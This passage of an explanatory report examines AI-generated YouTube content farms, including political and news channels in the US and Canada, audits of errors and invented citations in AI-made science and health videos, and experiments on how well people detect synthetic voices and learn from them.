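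After YouTube removed his channels for spam, Chan wrote on X that he had exposed "hypocritical socialists like Mamdani". He may believe this, but the removal also gave him a good reason to present himself as a political critic. The "anti-Dem" label on the dashboard shows that he chose the slant deliberately, but not whether he believed in it.

The war channels also look more commercial than political. DFRLab says their changes of subject are consistent with testing which conflicts attract the most viewers. But it didn't measure whether the videos favored one side, and a story about a destroyed Ukrainian port could work as Russian propaganda as well as earn advertising income.

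There is less evidence about the channels covering Democratic-run states. People close to Newsom suspected a foreign power, but Tani reports no evidence for that. The channels' hostility to Democrats is weak evidence of motive, because the search began with a Democratic governor's staff looking for attacks on him.

The operators' motive is hardest to judge in the Canadian case. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 channels promoting Alberta's secession, which had nearly 40 million views. Some used synthetic voices or avatars, and five used human presenters. One narrator said "cough" aloud, apparently reading a stage direction. The researchers transcribed 4,474 videos, divided them into one-minute segments and compared those that mentioned Alberta with segments from real secessionist channels. About 7 percent of the segments on the 20 channels favored joining the United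 States, compared with 0.6 percent on the real channels.

That difference could indicate a political aim, which Ross and colleagues consider plausible. It could also reflect the audience, since American views pay better than most, and most of the 491 commenters who mentioned their location named places in the United States. Those 491 are less than 1 percent of all commenters, so this is only weak evidence. Aengus Bridgman, one of the researchers, had earlier said he thought such videos were mainly meant to make money from clicks, according to Calgary Journal's *Spam videos use actors to spread false Canadian political news* (2025). Ross and colleagues later called the evidence on both origin and intent inconclusive.

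*The Infinite Slop Machine* (Neylan, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes another cluster of 20 channels that gave Canadians almost the opposite message, portraying Canada as strong and the United States as weak. It also describes a second group that posted mostly about the Philippines. The researchers couldn't tell whether the operators wanted money or influence. One of their hypotheses is that the operators are building an audience now so they can introduce targeted propaganda later. Until the propaganda appeared, such an operation would look the same as a commercial farm.

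The motive for running a channel can also change with its owner. Someone who builds a news channel purely for ad income can sell it, along with its subscribers, to a buyer who wants to promote a cause.

### Which networks investigators find

Each of these searches had a starting point, which affected what it could find:

| Investigation | Starting point | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
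| Ross and colleagues | Titles resembling those of one known channel | The same operators' videos on other subjects |
| Neylan and colleagues | Similar names, pictures, descriptions and schedules | Operators who vary all of these |
| Semafor, August | Videos that worried Newsom's staff | False stories about Republicans, and anything apolitical |
| Tani and Riddance | Matching scripts, music and websites | Operators who keep their channels separate |

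How researchers select channels also affects how much a similarity proves. Ross and colleagues searched YouTube for titles like those of a known channel, found more than 1,000 channels, and kept the 35 with the closest matches before narrowing these to 20, so similar titles in the final group are expected. The more than 25,000 news clip segments that the channels shared are better evidence, because the researchers hadn't selected for them. Similarly, Neylan and colleagues found five channels that had all opened on June 23, 2025, and posted their first videos two days later, which is strong evidence of a common operator. For their Canadian group, they treat the channels' shared opening year, 2025, as the best sign of a link, but many unrelated channels opened that year too.

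Even channels that share a presenter may not have the same operator. In *Pundit by Prompt*, a study for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Turner (2026) found one AI persona on 154 channels. They thought the channels probably shared a production system but couldn't confirm that the accounts belonged together. Different people may have bought the same template.

The totals from these studies can't be added together because several of the studies overlap. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) identified 42 AI channels posing as Canadian news sources, and the later Canadian studies may have counted some of them again.

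Investigators also rely heavily on operators' mistakes. The clues in these cases included a chatbot's suggestions left in by accident, visible watermarks from the video tool InVideo, videos uploaded to the wrong channel and a dashboard that anyone could find through Google. Automated searches for clusters can compare many more channels, but they still need shared features to match. An operator with five history channels, each with its own voice, name and schedule, would leave few such clues, and errors in history videos are unlikely to draw complaints from officials such as a governor's staff. YouTube's payment and login records might link the five channels immediately, but outside researchers have no access to them.

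## Checks of accuracy, including explainers about AI

Mistakes about enzymes, flaxseed or language models usually stay online unless a viewer who knows the subject checks the video. Most of these checks have come from teachers, doctors and science writers looking at videos in their own fields.

### How errors get into a video

In its video *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science videos, describes how it tried using AI in 2025 to research brown dwarfs, which are too heavy to be planets and too light to be ordinary stars. The AI invented or stretched details that made brown dwarfs more exciting. The team already doubted some of its facts, and the experts they consulted flagged the same ones and asked where the team had found them. One of the AI's better-looking sources was a news article that cited nothing and that a detection tool rated a 72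 percent match for AI writing. That score doesn't prove who wrote the article, but an article without sources couldn't have supported the claims anyway.

WordSpike, a site that summarizes videos, reports that Kurzgesagt found over 80 percent of the AI's information solid. A ten-minute script might contain 30 checkable claims, so up to six of them would be wrong or doubtful at that rate. Models have improved since, but a script is only right if every claim in it is. If a model gets each claim wrong with independent probability p, then

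chance of at least one error in n claims = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a script makes 30 claims and each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, 45 percent of such scripts will contain at least one mistake. If the chance is half a percent, 14 percent will.

Some mistakes come from outdated information. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so unless it searches the web while writing, it can present an overturned finding or a discontinued product as current.

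Copying adds to the problem, because many operators start from the transcript of somebody else's successful video. Suppose each rewrite corrects a share c of the errors it inherits and adds e new ones. After n rewrites the number of errors Eₙ follows

Eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)Eₙ + e

and settles at e ÷ c. If every rewrite adds two errors and corrects a tenth of the old ones, scripts end up with 20 errors each. If it corrects half of them, the number is four. These figures are assumed, but they show why a little checking at each step matters more than a slightly better model.

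AI-generated images can be wrong even when the accompanying words are accurate. In a test published by Duke University (2026), the tester asked ChatGPT for a picture of the separate, labeled atoms in aspirin, which has nine carbon, eight hydrogen and four oxygen atoms. ChatGPT repeatedly drew the wrong number of atoms, even after the tester pointed out the mistakes. *AI-generated videos in medical science popularization and education* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Han and colleagues of nine patient-education videos from three AI tools. The narration was accurate, but the images, though sharp, were not medically correct.

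According to WordSpike, Kurzgesagt has two or three people check each script, consults one to three experts and spends about 100 hours per video. At the $20 hourly wage assumed earlier for the Roman concrete video, those hours would cost $2,000. A channel earning $2.30 per thousand views would need about 870,000 views to cover that.

### A study that nobody could find

In the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues*, Jonathan Jarry traces one claim to its source. He examined the most popular video on Senior Secrets, a YouTube channel with 321,000 subscribers. The video, which had drawn 3.3 million views in two months, tells older people that a top heart surgeon wants them to skip walking and do five exercises instead. It uses stock footage, simple cartoons and probably a synthetic voice.

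The advice depends on a "groundbreaking" 2024 study from Copenhagen. The video's description gives a full reference to the *Scandinavian Journal of Medicine & Science in Sports*, volume 34, issue 3. Jarry found that issue on the journal's website, but the article wasn't in it, and a web search for the title found nothing. The study is invented, though this alone doesn't show whether the exercises are better than walking.

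A video on the channel Senior Book cited a University of Toronto study to say that eating flaxseed in oatmeal every day lowers blood pressure as well as medication does, without side effects. Jarry couldn't find that study, so he turned to a meta-analysis that pooled many trials. It concluded that whole flaxseed may reduce blood pressure, but none of the trials had compared flaxseed with medication. A viewer who acted on the video's claim might stop taking medication they need.

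Jarry then checked every scientific reference in the most popular videos of four such channels. Of 65 references, five were real and he could not find the other 60 (92 percent). The fake references mostly cited nonexistent papers in real issues of real journals. Some named a department as the author, which is a useful warning sign because papers normally list people as authors. Jarry chose the four channels himself from the dozens he had found, so 92 percent is not an estimate for health videos in general. He also checked only whether the papers existed, and a real paper may not support what the narrator says about it.

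### Audits in biology and medicine

The largest audit covers videos for first-year medical students. For *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos* (2025), Jones, Newman and colleagues ran ten searches, such as "how do enzymes work", on YouTube and TikTok in February and March 2025 and found 1,082 relevant videos in English. One researcher watched at least 30 seconds of each and flagged those with typical signs of AI, and three reviewers then watched the flagged videos in full. The team judged 57 videos (5.3 percent) to be slop, which it defines by a lack of human care, regardless of accuracy.

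On YouTube, 37 of 279 Shorts (13 percent) were slop, compared with 10 of 535 longer videos (2 percent). Jones and colleagues say their method could catch only obvious cases and probably missed better-made ones.

Two of the researchers listed the faults in these videos and in six more that they had found separately. They arrived at 16 types, five concerning content and the rest language, sound, pictures or organization. Some of the factual errors were absurd, such as the idea that biochemistry "allows the sun to rise and set". Most sounded plausible. Viewers of one video learned that adding more enzyme speeds up a reaction only to a certain limit. The standard formula for the rate is

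rate = k[E][S] ÷ (K + [S])

where [E] is the concentration of enzyme, [S] is the concentration of the substance it acts on, and k and K are constants. Doubling [E] doubles the rate. It is [S] that runs into a limit, since raising it from K to 9K takes the rate from 50 to 90 percent of the maximum. The script had swapped the two. The claim would hold only if there were more enzyme than substance, which Jones and colleagues say almost never happens.

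Misleading comparisons were common too. One script compared a channel that lets sodium into a cell to a beehive gate that worker bees open for the queen, but beehives have no such gate, and a queen rarely leaves. The synthetic voices also made mistakes, such as reading "ETC" (electron transport chain) as "et cetera", which is annoying but seldom prevents a viewer from following the explanation.

To count as slop, a video needed at least two of the 16 faults and at least one sign of what the researchers call careless speech. Every video they had identified as AI-made met this standard. This is weak evidence about AI videos in general, because visibly careless ones were more likely to be picked out in the screening and nobody scored the other 1,025 videos for the same faults. The slop videos on YouTube got about a tenth of the average daily views, but view counts varied so widely that the difference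 could be due to chance.

Taskin and Ak (2026), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human evaluation of anesthesia education videos*, did include a human-made group. Two anesthesiologists with at least ten years' experience scored 20 videos by human educators and 20 whose makers disclosed using generative AI:

| Scale | What it measures | AI-made | Human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN (maximum 80) | Reliability and information on treatment | 62.8 | 68.5 |
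| JAMA criteria (maximum 4) | Named authors, sources, disclosures and dates | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Global Quality Scale (maximum 5) | Flow and usefulness | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. The comparison favors the human-made videos because they came from academic institutions or professionally run channels. In other ways it favors the AI videos, because makers who disclose their tools are probably more careful than most, and because the researchers excluded repetitive videos, which farms produce in bulk. The researchers do not say that the raters were unaware of how each video was made.

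None of the three scales counts false statements. A rater using the JAMA criteria gives credit for listing sources, so a Senior Secrets video with a full set of invented references could score well unless someone looked them up.

Ma and colleagues reviewed ten studies of AI-made medical videos, including Taskin and Ak's, and report that most scored 2 out of 5 on the Global Quality Scale. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 4.5 in the anesthesia study. The difference may be partly because several of the ten teams generated a few videos themselves with a particular tool, whereas Taskin and Ak took theirs from YouTube. Half of the studies did not report their prompts, so other researchers can't repeat the work.

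Evidence on children's videos comes from journalists and doesn't include accuracy scores. BBC Newsround's *Bad science* and BBC Pidgin's *AI wey dem use to target children wit fake tori* (2023) report that journalists found more than 50 channels in over 20 languages using AI to spread false science, including claims that pyramids produce electricity and denial of human-caused climate change. The journalists also opened children's accounts on YouTube and watched genuine science videos. BBC Newsround reports that after four days YouTube began recommending the false ones as well, and that clicking on them led to more such recommendations. The BBC searched specifically for channels spreading false science, so its count can't be used to estimate what share of children's science videos is false.

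AI videos for younger children may contain nothing to check for accuracy. Many of the AI channels covered in The New York Times' *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* call themselves educational, but the pediatrician Jenny Radesky told the newspaper that the videos are meaningless and serve only to capture attention.

### Why explainers about AI are easy to get wrong

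None of these audits covers explainers about AI. Taskin and Ak's comes closest, because one of its four search terms was "artificial intelligence in anesthesia", but it doesn't report results by subject. No comparable audit of AI explainers seems to have been published, so any assessment of their accuracy has to rely on individual cases and on how the subject differs from biology.

Explainers about AI differ from others mainly in how quickly they go out of date. A correct script on the cell cycle will stay correct for years, while one on the best language model may be out of date before many people have watched it. For example, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first on a widely used index of model performance, with 61 points. Any video that called Opus 5 the newest Opus was wrong from the day Anthropic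 released Opus 5.5.

Explainers about AI can also get prices wrong. Developers pay $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) that they send to Opus 5 and $25 per million that it writes, so sending 1,000 tokens and getting back a 2,000-token script costs 5.5 cents. A narrator who says that the model "costs $5 per million tokens" would lead viewers to expect 1.5 cents.

Anthropic has not disclosed how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, Opus 5 contains, so any exact figure in a video is a guess or an invention. But a script about a new model seems incomplete without one, and a language model asked for a lively script may make up a number, just as Kurzgesagt's AI embellished the facts about brown dwarfs.

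The plan for an AI news video, AI News Now's *Episode 12* (2026), announces an apparently invented release. Dated April 26, 2026, the plan lists "Llama 4 405B" from Meta, along with a 70B version. Those sizes, 405 and 70 billion parameters, belong to Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. The Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 were called Scout and Maverick and came in other sizes. The mixture looks like what a model with old training data might produce, but a hurried human editor could have made the same mistake. The video was not yet online, so the error was found only in the plan, and nobody has shown that AI wrote it.

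Invented quotations are probably worse than invented products because they are harder to disprove. Jarry found that a Senior Book video attributed a warning about vegetables to a Dr. Mei Tanaka, in a paper he couldn't locate. A script about AI can attribute an invented quotation to a famous researcher. Viewers know that the researcher exists and gives many interviews, and a checker would have to go through all of them to show that the quotation was invented.

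AI can now supply false historical evidence too. *A16Z Brags That Its AI Is Great for Poisoning the Internet* (Novak, 2026) describes a clip, generated by Black Forest Labs' model Flux 3, of schoolchildren in the 1990s predicting how people would use computers. Justine Moore, a partner at an investor in the company, posted it to show how good the model was at historical footage. She singled out the last girl, whose awkward pauses make her more convincing. Moore disclosed where the clip came from, but anyone who uses it in a video about the history of computing can leave that out, and the audience would take it for an archive recording.

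Bad comparisons are the main problem in explanations of how AI works. A common one is that a chatbot looks up its answers in a giant database. This misleads viewers about why chatbots invent sources, since a database would return either a stored reference or nothing. The opposite simplification also misleads. Jones and colleagues write that generative AI tools cannot directly access external reality, which describes a model working only from its training. But many products search the web as they write, and the AI that Kurzgesagt tried in the same year returned sources. A script that applied Jones and colleagues' statement to all AI tools would be out of date, even though it cited a peer-reviewed paper.

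### Code-drawn explainers since September 2026

The videos that spread after the release of Opus 5.5 lack many of the old warning signs. Jones and colleagues found AI videos partly by garbled lettering, flickering animation and pictures that made no physical sense. A program that draws each frame produces sharp text and smooth movement whether the script is right or wrong. A screener who relied on the old signs would miss most of these videos.

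The published assessments do not measure accuracy. The people who tested Opus 5.5 for Karo made videos about their own newsletters, so they were well placed to judge whether the contents were true, but Karo asked only how satisfied they were. Six of the 21 testers gave a satisfaction score of 8 or more, and six gave 3 or less. Researchers who build such systems tend to report technical success, such as the share of programs that produce a video.

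Code removes some errors. A program with a list of 21 atoms will draw 21 atoms, which the image generator in the Duke test failed to do. But the same precision makes other errors more convincing. For example, an explainer might compare Opus 5's 61 points with a rival's 58. If the model that writes the program starts the vertical axis at 55, Opus 5's bar will be twice as tall as its rival's, although the scores differ by about 5 percent. Every number on the chart is correct, and a fact-checker who reads only the script won't notice the distortion.

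Some of the instruction packs for these videos require the model to check every spoken line and label against a primary source before rendering. An audit would have to test whether the model does this and whether it can assess the source correctly.

### What a sound audit would look like

An audit could start from questions that people ask, such as "how does ChatGPT work" or "which AI model is best", search for each from accounts with no history, and collect the top results. It should add a random sample of recent uploads, because search results leave out videos that few people find. Researchers should save every video on the day they find it, since makers can edit descriptions and platforms can remove channels.

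The human-made videos should match the AI-narrated ones in subject, length, month of upload and channel size. Using only universities' videos would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Identifying human-made videos is also hard, because a presenter on camera may be reading a chatbot's script, as presenters in the "ghost creator" network did. The researchers could sort videos by voice, which software and listeners can judge to some degree, and ask the makers whether a person or a chatbot wrote each script. Videos whose makers don't answer should form a separate group.

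Experts who hear a synthetic voice may expect mistakes and look harder for them. To prevent this, researchers can give the experts transcripts without channel names, or have one narrator record every script. A separate panel would compare the pictures with the words. At the end, each expert should guess how the videos were made. If the guesses are much better than chance, the scoring was not blind.

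For the scoring itself, the experts would break each script into claims and check them one at a time. What they need to look up depends on the claim:

| Claim about | Where to check it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Price or availability | The developer's announcements on the day of upload | Giving the input price as the whole price |
| Size or design | The developer's technical report | A figure that the developer never disclosed |
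| Performance | The benchmark's own results | Last season's leader in the present tense |
| A researcher's opinion | The original recording or text | An invented or shortened quotation |
| How a system works | Research papers and a specialist | A comparison that suggests the wrong mechanism |

A claim that was true on the day of upload should count as correct, with a separate note if it has since become false. Otherwise older videos would look carelessly made just because the facts have changed. Accuracy should also be scored separately from style. In the Northeastern University study of written slop that Weedon and colleagues discuss, accuracy and structure mattered most to professional editors when they judged answers to questions, but style and relevance mattered most when they judged news.

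A language model can rank videos much as experts do and still score them too high. Taskin and Ak found that ChatGPT-5's scores correlated strongly with those of the anesthesiologists, at 0.90 for DISCERN, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. *Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models* tested 20 models on videos that experts had already scored, and all of them tended to give higher scores than the experts. A model could help to pull out the claims and suggest where to look, with people making the decisions.

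The number of videos depends on how large a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of AI-narrated and human-made videos with a serious error. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With 20 videos per group, as in the anesthesia study, an audit would reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 60 percent versus 20 percent. Telling 40 percent from 25 percent takes about 150 videos per group, and telling 40 from 35 takes nearly 1,500.

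The middle option is affordable. Three hundred videos with 30 claims each contain 9,000 claims. At five minutes per claim, one expert would need 750 hours to check them all. Having two experts check every claim would take 1,500 hours in total and cost $75,000 at $50 an hour.

### Are human-made videos any better?

Defenders of AI video can point out that many human-made explainers are also poor. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Network Open* of 309 popular YouTube videos about cancer and diabetes by health professionals, three quarters of them physicians. Only about 20 percent of the videos had high-quality evidence behind them, while 62.5 percent had very little or none. The videos with the least support got roughly 35 percent more views than those with the most, although the margin of error runs from no difference to 81 percent more. *Evaluating the quality, reliability and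 readability of digital and artificial intelligence resources* (2026) compared information for parents with cancer and found no significant difference in reliability between YouTube videos, which averaged 3.0 out of 5, and AI-generated resources, which averaged 2.8.

A finding that half of AI-narrated explainers contain errors would mean little without a comparison to human-made ones. The errors can also differ in kind, since a doctor may overstate a weak study while a farm may cite a study nobody conducted. Viewers can look up the doctor's name and license, and the doctor has a reputation to lose, but many AI channels use a fictitious physician. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* found in 2026 that such accounts were still thriving on TikTok, about a year after the first press reports.

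The line between the two groups has also become less clear. Hank Green, one of the best-known American science communicators, admitted in August 2026 that he had relied heavily on ChatGPT to research scripts. Scientific American quotes him as calling his relationship with the tool "not healthy" and saying he had moved so fast that he no longer clearly understood his own process. He plans to work more slowly. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that many other creators began to reconsider their use of AI. A trusted human presenter can pass on an invented fact as easily as a synthetic voice can, and viewers have less reason to doubt the presenter.

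There is some support for the stronger claim that AI with a competent editor can do better than people did before. Ma and colleagues mention a system by Luo and colleagues that makes personalized videos for patients leaving an emergency department, and its videos were rated more accurate and complete than other ways of informing patients. In *My Christmas gift*, a post about a YouTube channel on theoretical computer science, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is enthusiastic about what human and AI animation tools make possible for a master explainer. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that learning will still depend on human curation.

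Zou and Xu used this method to write their paper on AI video. They used AI for the literature review, the simulation code and the first draft, and take responsibility for the paper's judgments. But their video team also shows how the editor gets cut. It set up a separate production line for videos that only have to meet a need, and kept only the steps required to meet the minimum standard and keep the videos consistent. A content farm has even less reason to keep an editor, since the checked version of the Roman concrete video cost almost four times as much as the unchecked one at American wages. The best AI can do with an expert in charge is therefore a poor guide to what a farm will publish.

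### Search results and training data

Errors in a video can spread to people who never watch it. In December 2025, the marketing software company SE Ranking analyzed over 50,000 health searches in Germany. eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, cited YouTube more often than hospitals, medical journals or government health agencies. *Google’s AI Overviews Are Citing YouTube More Than Medical Authorities* adds that more than 82 percent of the searches produced a summary. Google replied that it looks for high-quality material regardless of format.

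Hospitals and doctors also publish on YouTube, so a citation to the platform may lead to a good source. SE Ranking's published figures do not separate AI-made videos from the rest, and the number of cited videos with a synthetic narrator is unknown. TechSpot quotes Hannah van Kolfschooten, a health law researcher at the University of Basel, as saying the heavy reliance on YouTube suggests that visibility and popularity drive the system more than medical reliability. If she is right, a video with 3.3 million views and an invented study in its description is more likely to be cited than an accurate video that few people have seen.

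When Kurzgesagt researched brown dwarfs, an AI tool apparently relied on an AI-written article, which is a small-scale example of a similar loop. A script based on the tool's output could then become a source for another AI tool.

Less is known about training. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on material from public websites and partly on data generated by other models. Developers choose to use model-generated data and can filter it, so its use is not evidence that slop entered the training data. The risk comes from the public web material, which could include video descriptions, transcripts and articles based on them. Anthropic has not published a list of what it used. Weedon and colleagues include models trained on synthetic data among the feedback loops that need research.

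Researchers could study this by tracing a distinctive falsehood, such as the title of the Copenhagen paper. They could ask models about it with web search turned off, comparing models whose training data ended before the video appeared with later ones. If only the later models recognized the title, the video or something copied from it had probably entered their training data. The name Dr. Mei Tanaka would be a worse test, because it sounds common enough that a model could invent it even if it wasn't in the training data.

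## Experiments with listeners and viewers

Viewers who can't check a video's facts might be more careful if they could hear that the narrator was synthetic. Experiments have tested whether people notice synthetic voices, whether they learn less from them, and how they react when a voice is labeled as synthetic.

### Telling a synthetic voice from a human one

How often listeners mistake a synthetic voice for a human one depends on the kind of synthetic voice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested two kinds, both made with ElevenLabs software. Fifty listeners in the UK heard 40 human voices mixed with 40 generic synthetic ones, designed to match a given gender, age and accent. Another 50 heard the same human voices mixed with clones of those speakers. The first group judged 41 percent of the generic voices and 81 percent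 of the real ones to be human. The second group judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human.

Someone who answers "human" every time will get every human voice right without being able to hear any difference. Researchers therefore use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to hear a difference from a habit of giving one answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

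A listener's d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of human voices the listener calls human, F is the share of synthetic voices the listener calls human, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero means the listener can't tell the two apart. The average was 1.30 for generic voices and 0.10 for clones, and the average for clones was not reliably different from zero. In a follow-up that presented human, generic and cloned voices together, Lavan and colleagues report a d′ of 2.93 for generic voices, but their percentages imply about 0.9.

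A stock voice that a content farm picks from a menu may be no easier to spot than a clone, because companies also build stock voices from actors' recordings.

Other recent tests also found that people often misjudge whether a voice is real or AI-generated. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used clones of 220 Americans. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reused Lavan's clones with participants aged 18 to 30. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online game with 138 speech systems.

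| Test | Listeners | Synthetic voices identified correctly | Human voices identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 50 | 59% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Ivory and colleagues, clones | 172 | 51% | 56% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial services | 1,768 in the whole game | 61% | 64% |

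Müller and Choong also compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on synthetic voices, averaged over all systems, had hardly changed (from 72.9 to 71.2 percent), but accuracy on human voices had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. They conclude that people still hear the faults of synthetic speech as well as before but distrust real speech more. However, if listeners had only become more suspicious, they should also have caught more of the synthetic voices. The percentages imply that d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so players did become worse at telling the two apart.

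The players' distrust may also have been specific to the game. In Lavan's experiments, the share of "human" judgments for the same 40 human recordings fell from 81 to 62 percent only because the synthetic voices around them were better. Better fakes in the 2026 game could have had the same effect on players even if they trusted ordinary recordings as much as ever.

Listeners are poor judges of whether they have identified a voice correctly. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, people's confidence did not predict their accuracy for voices, although it somewhat did for faces. They tended to call a voice human if it had natural inflection, but relying on inflection did not make them more accurate. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, and their average accuracy was below chance.

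Practice helps a little if it comes with feedback. Müller and Choong's players got 67 percent right in their first five rounds and 71 percent after 15 rounds, and they stopped improving after about 20. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make them better at telling fake speech from real speech.

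### A short clip and a ten-minute video

The clips in Ivory's study lasted 2.75 seconds on average, so a ten-minute video contains more than 200 times as much speech. A longer sample gives a listener more chances to notice a mispronounced name or repeated intonation. Barrington and colleagues found that people were more accurate with longer clips, though the longest lasted 53 seconds, and with unscripted speech. The length of a farm's video therefore makes detection easier, but its scripted narration makes detection harder.

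Some faults occur only in long recordings, so listeners would not hear them in a three-second test. In *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models*, Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) describe a 22-minute lesson for Japanese high school students that they produced with Google's Gemini speech software. The software generated the audio in segments, and the voices changed slightly from one to the next. Students complained about this in their comments.

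People in these experiments, however, know that some voices are synthetic and only have to listen for them. Someone watching a video about Roman concrete is following the story and looking at pictures, usually with music playing. Barrington and Ivory both warn that people may therefore be worse at detecting synthetic voices outside the laboratory.

A test with radio listeners came closer to ordinary listening. Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) reports that the research company Crowd React Media played two short radio spots to 1,326 people. Half heard a professional voice actor and half heard an AI version, without knowing which. Afterward, 59 percent of those who heard the actor thought the voice was human, as did 55 percent of those who heard the AI. This gives a d′ of about 0.1, the same as for Lavan's clones.

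A voice that sounds synthetic doesn't necessarily put people off. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners who hadn't yet been told that some voices were AI-generated rated the generic AI voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (58 against 54 out of 100) and much more dominant. They later recognized most of those generic voices as synthetic. Attractiveness may be different, since the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* (2025) reports that people generally found AI voices less attractive than human ones.

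### The voice principle

According to the voice principle in research on learning from narrated pictures, people learn better from a normal human voice than from a mechanical one. *The Cognitive-Affective-Social Theory of Learning in digital Environments (CASTLE)* describes two early experiments by Richard Mayer and colleagues with a lesson on lightning. In one, people learned better from a narrator with a standard accent than from one with a foreign accent, and in the other, better from a human than from a machine. The differences appeared in transfer tests, where people apply the lesson to a new problem, such as how to make lightning less intense. Retention tests only measure how well they recall the lesson.

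The usual explanation is that a human voice makes the lesson feel like a conversation, and that people work harder to understand someone who is talking to them. If that is right, the advantage should shrink as synthetic voices come to sound human.

Experiments with newer software mostly fit this prediction, but one result exceeded it. In 2017, Craig and Schroeder found that people who heard a modern computer voice scored about half a standard deviation higher than those who heard a human recording (d = 0.54), and also did better than those who heard an older computer voice (d = 0.41). The social explanation can't account for a synthetic voice outperforming a real one, so the result may reflect the particular recordings used. In their follow-up, *Text-to-Speech Software and Learning* (2019), the modern and human voices gave similar results in most respects.

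In the best-controlled recent experiment, which Kumoi and colleagues summarize, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned 126 undergraduates to watch a real or AI-generated instructor with a human or synthetic voice. Content and length were the same in every condition. The voice had no direct effect on motivation or retention. The AI-generated instructors seemed less human, which lowered motivation and, through it, retention. A faceless channel avoids that problem because it has no instructor on screen.

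Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents’ image and voice*, found the older pattern again. Thirty university students watched lessons on how aircraft fly and did better on the transfer test when the voice was human. The sample was small, so the result needs repeating. Machine voices also vary widely with the software, which may explain much of the disagreement between studies.

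Cloned voices can be easier to follow than human ones. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes a test in which people typed out sentences they heard through static. They got 67.5 percent of the words right with cloned voices and 54.1 percent with human ones. This might help someone half-listening to a video on a bus.

### Separating the voice from the script

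Many comparisons of "AI videos" with human ones change several things at once. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) describes an experiment with 447 people in which the AI version of a management lesson had an AI-written script, AI graphics and an avatar. Test scores were equal, and people liked the human version slightly better. But the effects of a worse voice and a better script could have canceled each other out.

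In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025), the AI teacher used the human teacher's script and cloned voice. Its students learned more, but they could also ask it questions, so the study doesn't show that the voice caused the gain.

Kumoi and colleagues asked 245 students to compare a lesson narrated by a recorded teacher with lessons narrated by synthetic voices. The students did not rate the human voice higher on any of four measures. A further analysis, designed to show that the ratings were about equal and not just that no difference was found, supported this. However, the lessons also differed in content, order and length, and the students rated their own experience but took no test.

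*Adult learners recall and recognition performance and affective feedback* (2024) used a better design, in which a human instructor and an AI-generated presenter delivered the same 7.5-minute script on food hygiene. To measure the effects of both voice and script, researchers would need four videos with the same pictures, in which a human and a synthetic voice each read a human-written and an AI-written script.

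These tests measure how well people remember or apply what the narrator said, not whether it was true. If a synthetic voice teaches as well as a human one, viewers of the enzyme video that confused enzyme with substance will learn the mistake just as thoroughly.

The tests also make sure that people hear the whole lesson, which a video platform can't do. Medical students who tried AI-generated revision podcasts in *Ears for examinations* said the monotonous voice made it hard to keep paying attention, and those who finished more of the material learned more. If two narrators teach equally well per minute, but viewers stay six minutes with one and four with the other, the second group hears a third less, even though the voices would score equally in a laboratory test.

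### What a label changes

Most experiments on labels show people the same post with or without a notice that AI made it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments of this kind with AI-generated images. The effects are in standard deviations, and a change of −0.25 would move an average person's answer from the middle of the unlabeled group to about the 40th percentile:

| What people reported | First experiment | Second experiment |
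|---|---|---|
| Belief in the post's main claim | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Credibility of the image | Not measured | −0.34 |
| Willingness to share | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to "like" | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Interest in finding out more | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Willingness to comment | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

Labels reduced people's belief more than their desire to share. They also made people slightly less likely to look for more information, which is a drawback if labels are meant to get people to check.

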